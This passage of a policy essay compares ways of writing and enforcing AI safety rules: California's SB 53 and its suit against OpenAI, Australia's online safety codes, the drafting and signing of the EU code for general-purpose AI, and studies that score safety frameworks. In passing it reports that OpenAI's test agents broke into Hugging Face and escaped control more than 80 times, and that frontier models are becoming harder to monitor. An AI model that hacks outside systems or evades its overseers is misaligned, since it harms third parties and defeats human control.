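Other pressures work against the incentive. A company may want to reassure its customers, and a small maximum fine gives it little reason to cut a promise that is good for business. It may also face stricter rules in other jurisdictions. OpenAI's framework for SB 53, published in May 2026, covers the same four risks as the EU code. OpenAI probably wrote it with the EU code in mind too and promised more than California required.

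That framework led to the best-documented complaint under the Act. OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of the four risks, and to apply the safeguards for that tier. Forlini reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

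OpenAI did test these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that the older document has no assessment for loss of control, the risk OpenAI's agents had shown in July when they broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it may have kept its promise to assign them, but the Act also requires a large developer to publish summaries of the risk assessments it makes under its framework.

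The Midas Project had made an earlier complaint in February 2026 about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cyber risk, and the Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. Beatrice Nolan reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. It planned to clarify the text. Firms accused of breaking a rule often dispute its meaning, but under SB 53 they can also rewrite the rule for future cases.

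The state said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the Act's threshold for reporting incidents, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under SB 53, a loss of control must be reported only if it kills or injures someone. The legislature, not a company, wrote that definition. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of severe harm. That rule would probably have covered the break-in, and Pho reports that Wiener now thinks the state should have kept the original draft.

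In August 2026, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as wanting the Act to "be amended to expand safeguards". The request may be both sincere and self-interested, since a company that expects to tighten its own controls after an accident has good reason to want its rivals to do the same.

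### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws and not SB 53. One, the Unfair Competition Law, bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other allows suits against a public nuisance, an activity that endangers or interferes with the community at large.

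California accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws, and of misleading people about its precautions. The state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

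OpenAI's own rules are secondary in the state's case. The state alleges in its complaint that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and argues that its assurances about safety were therefore misleading. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice, so a breach of SB 53 could form part of the unfair competition claim. But the state could win on public nuisance even if OpenAI had never published a framework.

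Deception suits and SB 53 can both punish a company for claiming to do more than it does, so careful lawyers will cut its promises. A nuisance suit instead depends on the danger the company created, so vague wording protects the company much less. General law of this kind can partly make up for a weak framework, but only after something has gone wrong.

The state has also struggled to find out what happened. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but answered the subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this account and told Boone that it had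 engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Under Braithwaite's model, government inspectors would already have been checking the company's compliance group and wouldn't have had to start with a subpoena after an attack.

SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. But it doesn't require anyone to tell the state when executives overrule the safety staff.

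Campaign groups cannot enforce the Act either, because only the attorney general can sue under it. Four non-profits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies that month relied instead on the Unfair Competition Law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Ayres and Braithwaite would have let such groups enforce the companies' own rules directly.

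### Australia's online safety codes

Australia gives its regulator the power that California left out. Under the Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations write codes on how companies in a whole sector, such as social media or search engines, should deal with illegal and harmful material. The eSafety Commissioner, an independent official, registers a code only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". If it doesn't, the Commissioner can write a binding standard to replace it. Unlike Braithwaite's model, in which each firm writes its own rules, the Australian system has one text for a whole sector.

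The first codes dealt with the worst material, including child sexual abuse and support for terrorism. Six associations submitted final drafts covering eight sectors in March 2023, after the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, warned them that earlier versions were probably too weak. She announced most of her decisions that June.

| Sector | Decision in 2023 | Rules that apply now |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, app stores, hosting, internet providers, equipment makers | Registered in June | Five industry codes, since December 2023 |
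| Search engines | Sent back in June, registered in September | Industry code, since March 2024 |
| Messaging, email, dating and game chat | Refused in June | Commissioner's standard, since December 2024 |
| Websites, apps and online storage | Refused in June | Commissioner's standard, since December 2024 |

The associations wrote the search code before Microsoft and Google added generative AI to their search engines. Inman Grant asked for a new version, and the associations added duties to stop search engines' AI tools from producing child abuse material. The regulator got the rule it wanted in about three months without writing it.

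The two refused codes had a more basic gap. Companies can find known abuse images by "hash matching". Software turns each file into a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images investigators have already identified. The draft for messaging did not require email services and some partly encrypted messaging services to look for known images. The draft for websites and apps did not require online storage services, such as Apple's iCloud and Microsoft's OneDrive, to do so.

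The associations were probably trying to protect their members' existing practices. In December 2022 the Commissioner had published companies' mandatory responses to legal notices. These showed that Apple and Microsoft did not scan files stored in iCloud and OneDrive for known abuse images, although Microsoft had helped invent a leading tool for finding them. The refused code would have let both companies continue storing files without scanning them for such images.

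### A refused clause and its replacement

The Commissioner's replacement for the messaging code covers the email and partly encrypted services that the refused clause left out. A provider must use suitable systems to detect and remove known child abuse material, unless this isn't technically feasible or reasonably practicable. It also doesn't have to build a weakness into its encryption. A provider that relies on one of these exceptions must take other appropriate action. Under the refused draft, an email company could have done no detection without having to justify it.

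The exceptions came partly from criticism. When the Commissioner published draft standards in November 2023, Apple and several privacy groups warned that they could force companies to break end-to-end encryption, which stops even the provider from reading a message. The final text of June 2024 states that companies don't have to break it. So companies still influenced the rule after losing the right to draft it, but they had to persuade the regulator in a public consultation, alongside groups with other interests.

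The standards are also easier to enforce than the codes. If a company breaks a code, the Commissioner must first order it to comply and can seek a penalty only if it disobeys. Breaking a standard directly breaches the Act and carries civil penalties. The maximum penalty for a company is A$49.5 million in both cases, roughly 30 times California's maximum.

The standard for websites and apps also covers some AI services, including those that can generate abuse material and platforms that distribute AI models. In September 2025 the Commissioner formally warned a British company whose "nudify" services used AI to make fake nude images of real people, including schoolchildren. The Commissioner says the company blocked Australian users that November. After the Commissioner raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms to require people who upload models to try to prevent their use for making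 abuse material. Neither result required a court to impose a penalty.

### AI companion chatbots

A second set of nine codes protects children from material that is legal for adults, such as pornography, and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Inman Grant registered three in June 2025 but held back the other six and asked for stronger commitments, including on AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. School nurses had told her office that some children aged ten and eleven spent hours a day with them. She made clear that she would write standards herself if the associations didn't improve their drafts.

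They did, and she registered all six that September. Since March 2026, a company offering a companion chatbot in Australia has had to assess the risk that it will produce sexually explicit material or encourage self-harm. If the risk is high, the company must check users' ages and keep children away from the material. Asking users to tick a box saying they are over 18 isn't enough.

There was little public debate about companion chatbots when Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2021. The regulator could add them within months because the associations had drafts ready and had learned in 2023 that she would replace a code she found too weak. She did not refuse any of the second set of codes. The associations may have learned what she would accept, or she may have become easier to satisfy. The new duties on chatbots suggest that the threat of replacement still had some effect.

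### The power to refuse a draft

California and Australia both make firms' written promises enforceable, but only Australia lets a regulator object to what a draft leaves out. California can fine OpenAI for failing to assign the risk tiers it promised, but it couldn't have told the company to add a fourth tier or make the third one stricter. The Australian Commissioner found and filled a gap before any company had broken a rule.

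Refusing a draft delays the rules. The five codes registered in June 2023 applied six months later, and the two standards applied a year after that. During that year, email and storage companies had no enforceable duty under this scheme to look for known abuse images, although a weak code would have brought in some of the other safeguards. Braithwaite expected companies willing to accept tougher rules to start following them while the regulator argued with the rest. This works when each firm has its own rules, but when one code covers a whole sector, the argument delays the rules for willing companies too.

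The Australian regulator also had an easier question. Hash matching had existed since 2009, many companies already used it, and the Commissioner had made others explain why they didn't. Nobody has a comparable tool for preventing loss of control over a frontier model. An official asked to approve OpenAI's tiers would have little to compare them to when judging whether they were strict enough, and might defer to the company. Approval could then leave the public worse off, because after an accident OpenAI could tell a court that the state had accepted its safeguards.

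Vague wording is easier to judge. An official can see without lab tests that a court could hardly enforce a promise to test "as appropriate". If regulators could send back frameworks for vagueness alone, developers would lose one of the easiest ways to promise less, though they could still promise very little in clear terms.

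## The case for independent experts drafting and firms signing

In California and Australia, companies or their associations write the first text and the state responds to it. For general-purpose AI models, the European Union instead had thirteen independent experts write the code. Companies commented on the drafts and then chose whether to sign, but the AI Act binds them either way. Supporters hope this approach will draw on the companies' knowledge without letting them decide what the text says.

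The EU chose this method partly because it was short of time. Legislators brought general-purpose AI into the Act late in the negotiations, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, and left the duties vague. For example, the developer of a very capable model must assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the Act doesn't explain how. Standards bodies would normally supply such details, but a standard usually takes about three years and the duties were to start in August 2025. The experts finished the code in eleven months, Soder and Prović note in *From Code to Compliance* (2025). Harmonised standards should supplement it in a few years.

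### How the Commission chose the drafters

The Commission's AI Office asked for volunteers on July 30, 2024. Companies, campaign groups, rights-holders and academics could apply to take part, and independent experts could apply to lead one of four working groups. The selection criteria were expertise, independence, and a balance of countries and genders, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

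One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the others covered the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna led the group on assessing risks, and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, led the one on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on how companies govern themselves. The vice-chairs included Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers behind Stanford's transparency index.

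None of the 13 biographies the Commission published lists a current job at an AI developer. One vice-chair, Alexander Zacherl, had worked at DeepMind before helping to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute. All 13 were outsiders in the strict sense, since the code would not bind them. Some in industry thought the Commission had relied too heavily on outsiders. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, complained that "members of civil society" led the groups, and warned of "possibly dangerous rules".

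### What a thousand participants could do

Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online plenary on September 30, 2024. Industry made up roughly 20% of the participants, according to *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Participants could comment on each draft at a working group meeting or in writing within two weeks. By the end, the European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

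| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2024 | First plenary |
| October 23, 2024 | First workshop for model providers |
| November 2024 | First draft |
| December 19, 2024 | Second draft |
| March 11, 2025 | Third draft |
| May 2, 2025 | Legal deadline passes without a code |
| July 10, 2025 | Final text |
| August 1, 2025 | Commission and AI Board approve the code |
| August 2, 2025 | The Act's duties for model providers begin |

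The typical participant had less influence than these totals suggest. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl, reports that participants in the meetings could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. The deadline to request a speaking slot sometimes passed before the document under discussion had arrived.

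Voting on questions favours groups that can organise support in advance, which was difficult without a list of participants. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for one but didn't get it. She wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies.

Companies that develop general-purpose models could also meet the chairs in separate workshops. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) gives the reason that the code is mainly addressed to them. The first workshop took place before there was a draft, so the companies could discuss the content with the chairs while it was still undecided, although anyone could have answered an earlier written consultation. The Commission promised to give all participants minutes of the workshops, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they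 never received them.

Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-speech organisation, said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were possible. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society.

### How the duty on discrimination changed

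The code lists risks that every signatory with a model in the most capable class must assess. In the second draft, the list included "large-scale, illegal discrimination".

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained lobbying papers in which Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that considering the risk of discrimination become optional. The third draft made it optional. A company would have to consider discrimination only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

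According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters said they made the change because a developer can't know every way others will use its model, so the companies that build products on it should answer for violations of people's rights. This argument is reasonable for harms that depend on the product. It is weaker for a bias that comes from the model's training, because every product built on the model may inherit the bias and the companies selling those products may be unable to remove it.

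Critics thought the change contradicted the Act. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from a digital rights group, pointed out that the Act gives discrimination and loss of privacy as examples of the risks at issue. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from several organisations, objected that the draft had also made measures against child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary. ANSA (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament called the narrowing of the law "dangerous, undemocratic".

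The final code is a compromise. Discrimination is still missing from the list of four risks that every such signatory must assess. But a signatory must also look for other systemic risks from its model, including risks to fundamental rights, and assess any it finds. The company itself judges whether a risk is serious enough to count. Google and Microsoft therefore got most of what they had asked for, and the protesters won back part of what the third draft had dropped.

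### Outside testing and copyright

The companies had less success opposing outside testing. Technology industry bodies called the third draft's external risk assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Their objection had some legal basis, since the Act's preamble allows either internal or external testing.

Campaigners disagreed about whether the third draft was an improvement. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought companies would find it harder to exempt themselves from outside assessment than under the second draft. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group, thought the third draft still left too much room for exemptions based on a company's own expertise or on "similarly safe" models. The final text keeps the exemption for similarly safe models, but having good in-house testers doesn't exempt a company from using outside ones.

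Copyright caused the most resistance, according to a non-profit participant quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory. Early drafts would have required "copyright due diligence" on datasets that developers got from others. Google and Microsoft objected that companies would have to prove their own innocence. The third draft replaced this requirement with a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about the data.

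The final copyright chapter replaces the third draft's "best efforts" wording with unqualified commitments, according to the law firm Freshfields. For example, a signatory must use web crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file listing what crawlers may not collect from a website. But the chapter's rules on gathering data apply to a company's own web crawling, and the chapter no longer includes the duty to check other people's datasets. It therefore offers less than the early drafts did to an author whose pirated book reached a developer in a ready-made dataset.

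Protection for whistleblowers also shrank. Soder and Prović write that earlier drafts had their own provisions, while the final text refers only to the EU's existing directive, which probably wouldn't cover employees in the United States, where most of the largest developers have their headquarters.

The published drafts are better evidence of industry influence than the interviews about US policy, because anyone can compare a company's request with the next version of the text. As with OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act, though, a match doesn't prove the request caused the change.

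### The charge of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation on April 30, 2025, while the experts were still working on the final text. They alleged that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had used them to weaken the code (Euronews, 2025). The Commission replied that everyone involved had "the same opportunity to engage" and used the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

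This reply doesn't fit the Commission's plans. In its July 2024 call for participants, the Commission offered model providers separate workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". It could have defended the workshops by saying that the drafters needed technical information from the companies. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. The developers were a small minority at the large meetings, but they had more direct access to the people writing the text.

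The two campaign groups also raised concerns about the consultants the Commission had hired to support the process. The French firm Wavestone had helped Microsoft promote its AI assistant in France and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, a partner of several large developers, had bought another of the contractors. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and sometimes summarised written comments for the drafters, a task where bias could do harm. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be politically problematic. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

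Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious charge in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They wrote on June 30, in the last weeks before the code came out, that a few leading US companies had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had retired from a senior post at the Commission that year. After the code came out, five members of the European Parliament complained of last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker measures on risk. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that most providers had "reportedly" seen the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted.

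Gardhouse and colleagues also conclude that industry shaped the code to a significant extent, but their paper cites the June article and Oueslati co-wrote both pieces, so it isn't independent confirmation. The unequal access to the chairs is well established, because the Commission announced it. The evidence of early access to the final text is weaker, and the effect on the content was uneven. If only companies saw the text in June, they still didn't stop the copyright wording from becoming firmer or get outside testing removed.

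### Signatures as a bargaining tool

Companies could also influence the code by threatening not to sign it. The Commission wanted well-known signatories, and a code without them would have looked like a failure. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters didn't want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". Nemitz and Oueslati likewise write that when officials measure success by signatures, a company can demand changes in return for signing.

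Some campaigners faced a similar choice with less leverage. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, although they knew the Commission could then say they had helped write the code.

The drafters' independence doesn't remove this pressure, because it comes from the need for companies to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission could counter it by approving the code through an implementing act, a legal measure that would give the code general validity across the EU even without the companies' signatures. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) explains that a committee of national experts could block this by a qualified majority. The Commission has so far relied on voluntary signatures. Australia's online safety regulator, by contrast, showed in 2023 that she would impose her own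 rules if the industry's were too weak.

The approval was also a weak check. If the Commission and the AI Board had found the code inadequate on August 1, 2025, the Commission would have had to write common rules itself. The companies' duties began the next day, so refusal would have left them with new obligations and no agreed guide. The Commission also says it can only accept or reject the code as a whole. It gave that answer to a member of the European Parliament who complained that the code seemed to excuse some developers from recording how much energy they use, although the Act requires it. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the complaint in February 2026. An authority that can't amend a text, and sees the final version three weeks before the deadline, will usually approve it. However, the AI Office oversaw the drafting from the beginning and had plenty of chances to raise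 problems earlier.

### What the drafters took from the companies

Outsiders wrote the safety chapter, but many of its ideas came from the companies. Its central requirement is a written framework for managing risk, which Soder and Prović say mirrors policies OpenAI and Anthropic already had. The Ada Lovelace Institute also thought the third draft drew largely on companies' existing practices and their promises under international agreements.

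The drafters had good reason to borrow methods from the leading companies. The Act requires "state-of-the-art" methods, and few people outside those companies had tried any on frontier models. Borrowing also reduced the risk of writing a rule that no engineer could follow.

The code mostly adds precision and a duty to report. A company writing its own policy can choose which risks to cover, when to test and what to tell the government. The code names four risks, requires signatories to set risk thresholds in advance and specifies when in a model's life they must assess it. Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model around the time of release. Soder and Prović conclude that the code gives legal weight to norms that companies and governments already largely agreed on, with copyright as the main exception.

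Some duties in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice resemble practice in older industries. Under the code, companies should divide responsibility for risk among those who take the risks, those who support and monitor them, those who check the work independently, and the board that oversees them all. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares these duties with best practice in other safety-critical industries. The report, published in October 2026, also considers how companies should interpret this part of the code, which was still unclear more than a year after they began signing it.

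Companies also keep a lot of freedom. They must use state-of-the-art safeguards, but the code doesn't specify which ones, and they set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The outside experts decided what companies must examine and document, but left them much of the decision about how much risk to accept.

Companies resisted hardest on copyright and outside testing, where the drafters asked for more than companies wanted to give. Partly for that reason, firms' acceptance of the parts borrowed from their existing practices is weak evidence that they will accept whatever outsiders write. A developer that already had a safety framework gave up little by agreeing to keep one.

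### What a company gains by signing

A signature mainly changes how the AI Office deals with a company. The European Commission sets out the differences in its guidance on signing:

| Matter | Company that signs | Company that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that it obeys the Act | Follows the code | Reports its own measures and explains why they are enough |
| What officials monitor | Whether it follows the code | Whether its own measures meet the Act's requirements |
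| Requests for information and access to models | Fewer | Possibly more, throughout a model's life |
| Changing its mind | Can withdraw at any time | Can sign at any time |

Signatories were also treated more leniently in the first year. The European Commission said that until August 2, 2026, the AI Office would treat a signatory that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently.

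The possible fines make this treatment more valuable. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue for breaking the Act. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with at most $1 million for each violation under California's SB 53. In extreme cases, the Commission can also order a model off the market.

The code also affects companies that refuse to sign it. The Commission suggests that they explain their own measures through a "gap analysis" that compares them with those in the code. A company can choose different methods, but officials will still use the experts' text as the benchmark. Nemitz and Oueslati predict that American judges might also treat a refusal to follow the code as a failure to take reasonable care, though this is much less certain than the extra paperwork for the Commission.

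### Who signed, and why Meta refused

The signatories range from Amazon, Microsoft and IBM to small European developers such as Pleias and LINAGORA. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two of Europe's better-known AI companies, also signed. The best-known Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are absent. An earlier European Commission list had 28 names. Eight of them are no longer listed, and one new name has been added. All eight were little-known organisations, so the change hardly affects the code's coverage of frontier developers.

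xAI signed only the safety chapter. In May 2025 an official had told Kroet that signing parts of the code wasn't yet on the table, so the Commission became more flexible during the last months. This brought in a major developer that might otherwise have stayed out. It also let xAI avoid the code's copyright commitments.

Meta announced on July 18, 2025, that it would not sign the code at all. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. Kaplan also argued that the code would slow the development of advanced AI in Europe and hold back European companies that wanted to build on that AI. Leaders of some large European businesses had raised similar concerns and asked for more time.

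The Commission denies that the code adds obligations beyond those in the Act. Meta's complaint that it does has some basis when it comes to outside testing, since the Act requires evaluation but doesn't clearly require outsiders to do it. A company that disagrees with this part of the code may refuse to sign and try to show that its internal tests are just as good.

The timing of Meta's refusal makes it harder to tell how much the code's content mattered. In February 2025, five months before the final version, Kaplan said the company wouldn't sign the draft then under discussion. Nemitz and Oueslati take this as evidence that Meta's decision had little to do with the text, and suggest that US companies also used refusal to signal support for the Trump administration's opposition to European regulation. But the third draft and the final code changed in response to industry complaints, and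 Meta may have found the changes too small. Google had also expressed doubts about joining, but it signed.

Most interested groups were partly dissatisfied with the final code. Andrews reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, still found it too prescriptive but acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures. WITNESS called it more balanced than the earlier drafts but thought the private sector's interests had still come first. Partnership on AI was probably the most satisfied participant. *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* says that most of the group's recommendations appear in the final text. Large technology companies founded the non-profit, though its members also include campaign groups and universities.

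### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. On August 24 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Mätzler describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects companies to be ready. Providers of the most capable models also received questions about their duties on systemic risk.

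The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its own testing and opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models. A company's own voluntary policy gives outsiders no public authority to complain to. With these channels, an employee who sees a company skip a required test can now report it to an authority that can demand documents and impose a fine.

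In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, how the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, Uuk reports. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Both companies have signed the code, so signing doesn't protect a company from further questions. Signing also didn't prevent the incidents, although the code may not have fully applied to some of the models involved, because models on the market before August 2, 2025, don't have to comply with the Act until August 2, 2027.

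In an open letter, three non-profits, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, have asked EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and the removal of models where necessary. They point out that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including figures for computing power and the results of safety tests. A false answer about computing power could currently keep a model out of the strictest category.

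Nobody can yet tell whether the code has made models safer. The first formal requests are less than four months old, and as far as is known, the Commission has only asked questions so far. Even if signatories turn out to test more or report incidents sooner than they did before August 2025, the alarm after the Hugging Face break-in could be part of the reason. The Commission's treatment of Meta will be easier to observe. If Meta faces no more requests and no harder questions than Google does, companies will have less reason to sign the next version of the code.

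## Which authors write stricter rules

The EU code went further on copyright and outside testing than companies wanted, but one code isn't enough evidence that outsiders usually write stricter rules. To test that, researchers need to score many texts by different authors in the same way. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) is one large comparison of this kind, covering 112 sets of AI principles, guidelines and strategies from 25 countries. It is now mainly of historical interest, because governments, companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) published these documents between January 2016 and July 2019, years before ChatGPT or the first frontier safety framework.

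The researchers listed 25 topics, such as privacy, bias and misinformation. Two of them independently read each document and scored every topic 0 if the document left it out, 1 if it mentioned it in passing and 2 if it discussed it properly. Breadth is the number of topics a document covers, and depth is its average score across all 25.

| | Governments and international bodies | NGOs, including universities | Companies |
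|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |
| Breadth (out of 25) | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Depth (out of 2) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Share that discuss a specific law in detail | Over half | About a third | About a fifth |

The companies' documents look shallower mainly because they cover less. A missing topic counts as zero, so a narrow document gets a low depth score even if it covers its topics thoroughly. When Schiff and colleagues left out the missing topics, all three groups averaged between 1.5 and 1.63. The companies' documents were also about a third as long as the others, which may explain some of the difference in breadth.

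Companies, NGOs and governments also emphasized different topics. Companies gave relatively high priority to bias and transparency, problems that engineers can claim to fix. NGOs wrote more than companies did about accountability, hostile uses of AI and misinformation, and governments wrote more about unemployment and economic growth.

This study mostly measures scope, one of the four parts of stringency, but a document can discuss 20 topics at length without requiring anything of anyone. Schiff and colleagues considered recording whether each document proposed any monitoring, and by whom, but found such details largely absent or too hard to code reliably. Outsiders wrote about more of AI's problems than companies did, but few authors of any kind proposed a way to check whether anyone was addressing those problems.

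### Scores for company safety frameworks

Frontier safety frameworks contain more definite promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies that agreed at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish one. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, adapted the 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies risks, how it measures them, what it does about them and who is in charge, with each area counting for a quarter of the total.

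One criterion, for example, is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological risks. Companies score between 0% and 100% on each criterion. A company that says it "may consider" a step gets less credit than one that promises to take it.

Anthropic got the highest total, 34%, and OpenAI came second with 33%. The median was 18%, and the Canadian developer Cohere came last with 8%. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% on explaining how they decide whether to release a model. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and all 12 scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

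These totals don't show that outsiders would have written stricter frameworks. All 12 frameworks came from companies, and SaferAI compared them with an ideal it calls "aspirational", so any real text might score badly, including one by outsiders. SaferAI's researchers note that their criteria resemble parts of the EU code, but they didn't score the code.

A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Each of those provisions already appears in some company's framework, so a lack of workable ideas can't explain the gap, and companies seem to promise less than they know how to do.

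SaferAI also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, one of the 12 in the study. It came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. G42 promised yearly outside audits and set up a management committee for AI risk, which ten of the other companies' frameworks don't do at all. This is the closest the study comes to testing outside authorship, but the test is weak because SaferAI would naturally have advised G42 to do what SaferAI scores highly.

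xAI weakened its rules before adopting them. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the final version of August 2025 left them out. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of its cyber capabilities. xAI may have dropped the thresholds for other reasons, but a company that writes its own rules can remove a limit that its product has already passed. An outside author has no product to protect but may face pressure from companies that do, as with the EU code.

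A later evaluation, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), uses SaferAI's list of questions with different judges. Experts chosen by the institute graded each company's framework and decided for themselves how much weight to give each question. The table compares their grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | SaferAI's score, 2025 | Institute's grade, December 2025 | Institute's grade, July 2026 |
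|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

Mistral and DeepSeek, which have published no framework, got an F in July. Alibaba and the Chinese developer Z.ai haven't published one either but got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

Anthropic's grade rose in the same half-year that it dropped its policy's unconditional promise on risk. One of the experts wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel also criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause. A framework can become more detailed while its most important promise gets weaker, and a single grade does not show this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar difference between companies, with some frameworks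 providing for the deletion of a dangerous model and others only for a pause in its development.

### Who sponsors the strict ecolabels

Ecolabels, the seals that mark products as better for the environment, allow a fairer comparison of authors. Trade associations, independent groups and governments all sponsor them, and each must decide what to ask of companies and who checks compliance. *The institutional design of ecolabels*, by Darnall, Ji and Potoski, compares 189 labels based in rich countries. Independent organisations, such as environmental groups and standard-setters with no industry affiliation, sponsored 117 of them, trade associations 41 and governments 31.

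The researchers used a survey in which label managers said whether their label had each of seven rules. The table gives the share of labels with each rule.

| Rule | Independent | Government | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must supply performance data | 79% | 90% | 93% |
| Sponsor assesses environmental or social impacts | 70% | 71% | 46% |
| Products must improve over time | 62% | 61% | 44% |
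| An independent third party carries out audits | 64% | 68% | 49% |
| An independent third party certifies products | 68% | 55% | 54% |
| Companies report how they correct failures | 80% | 65% | 68% |
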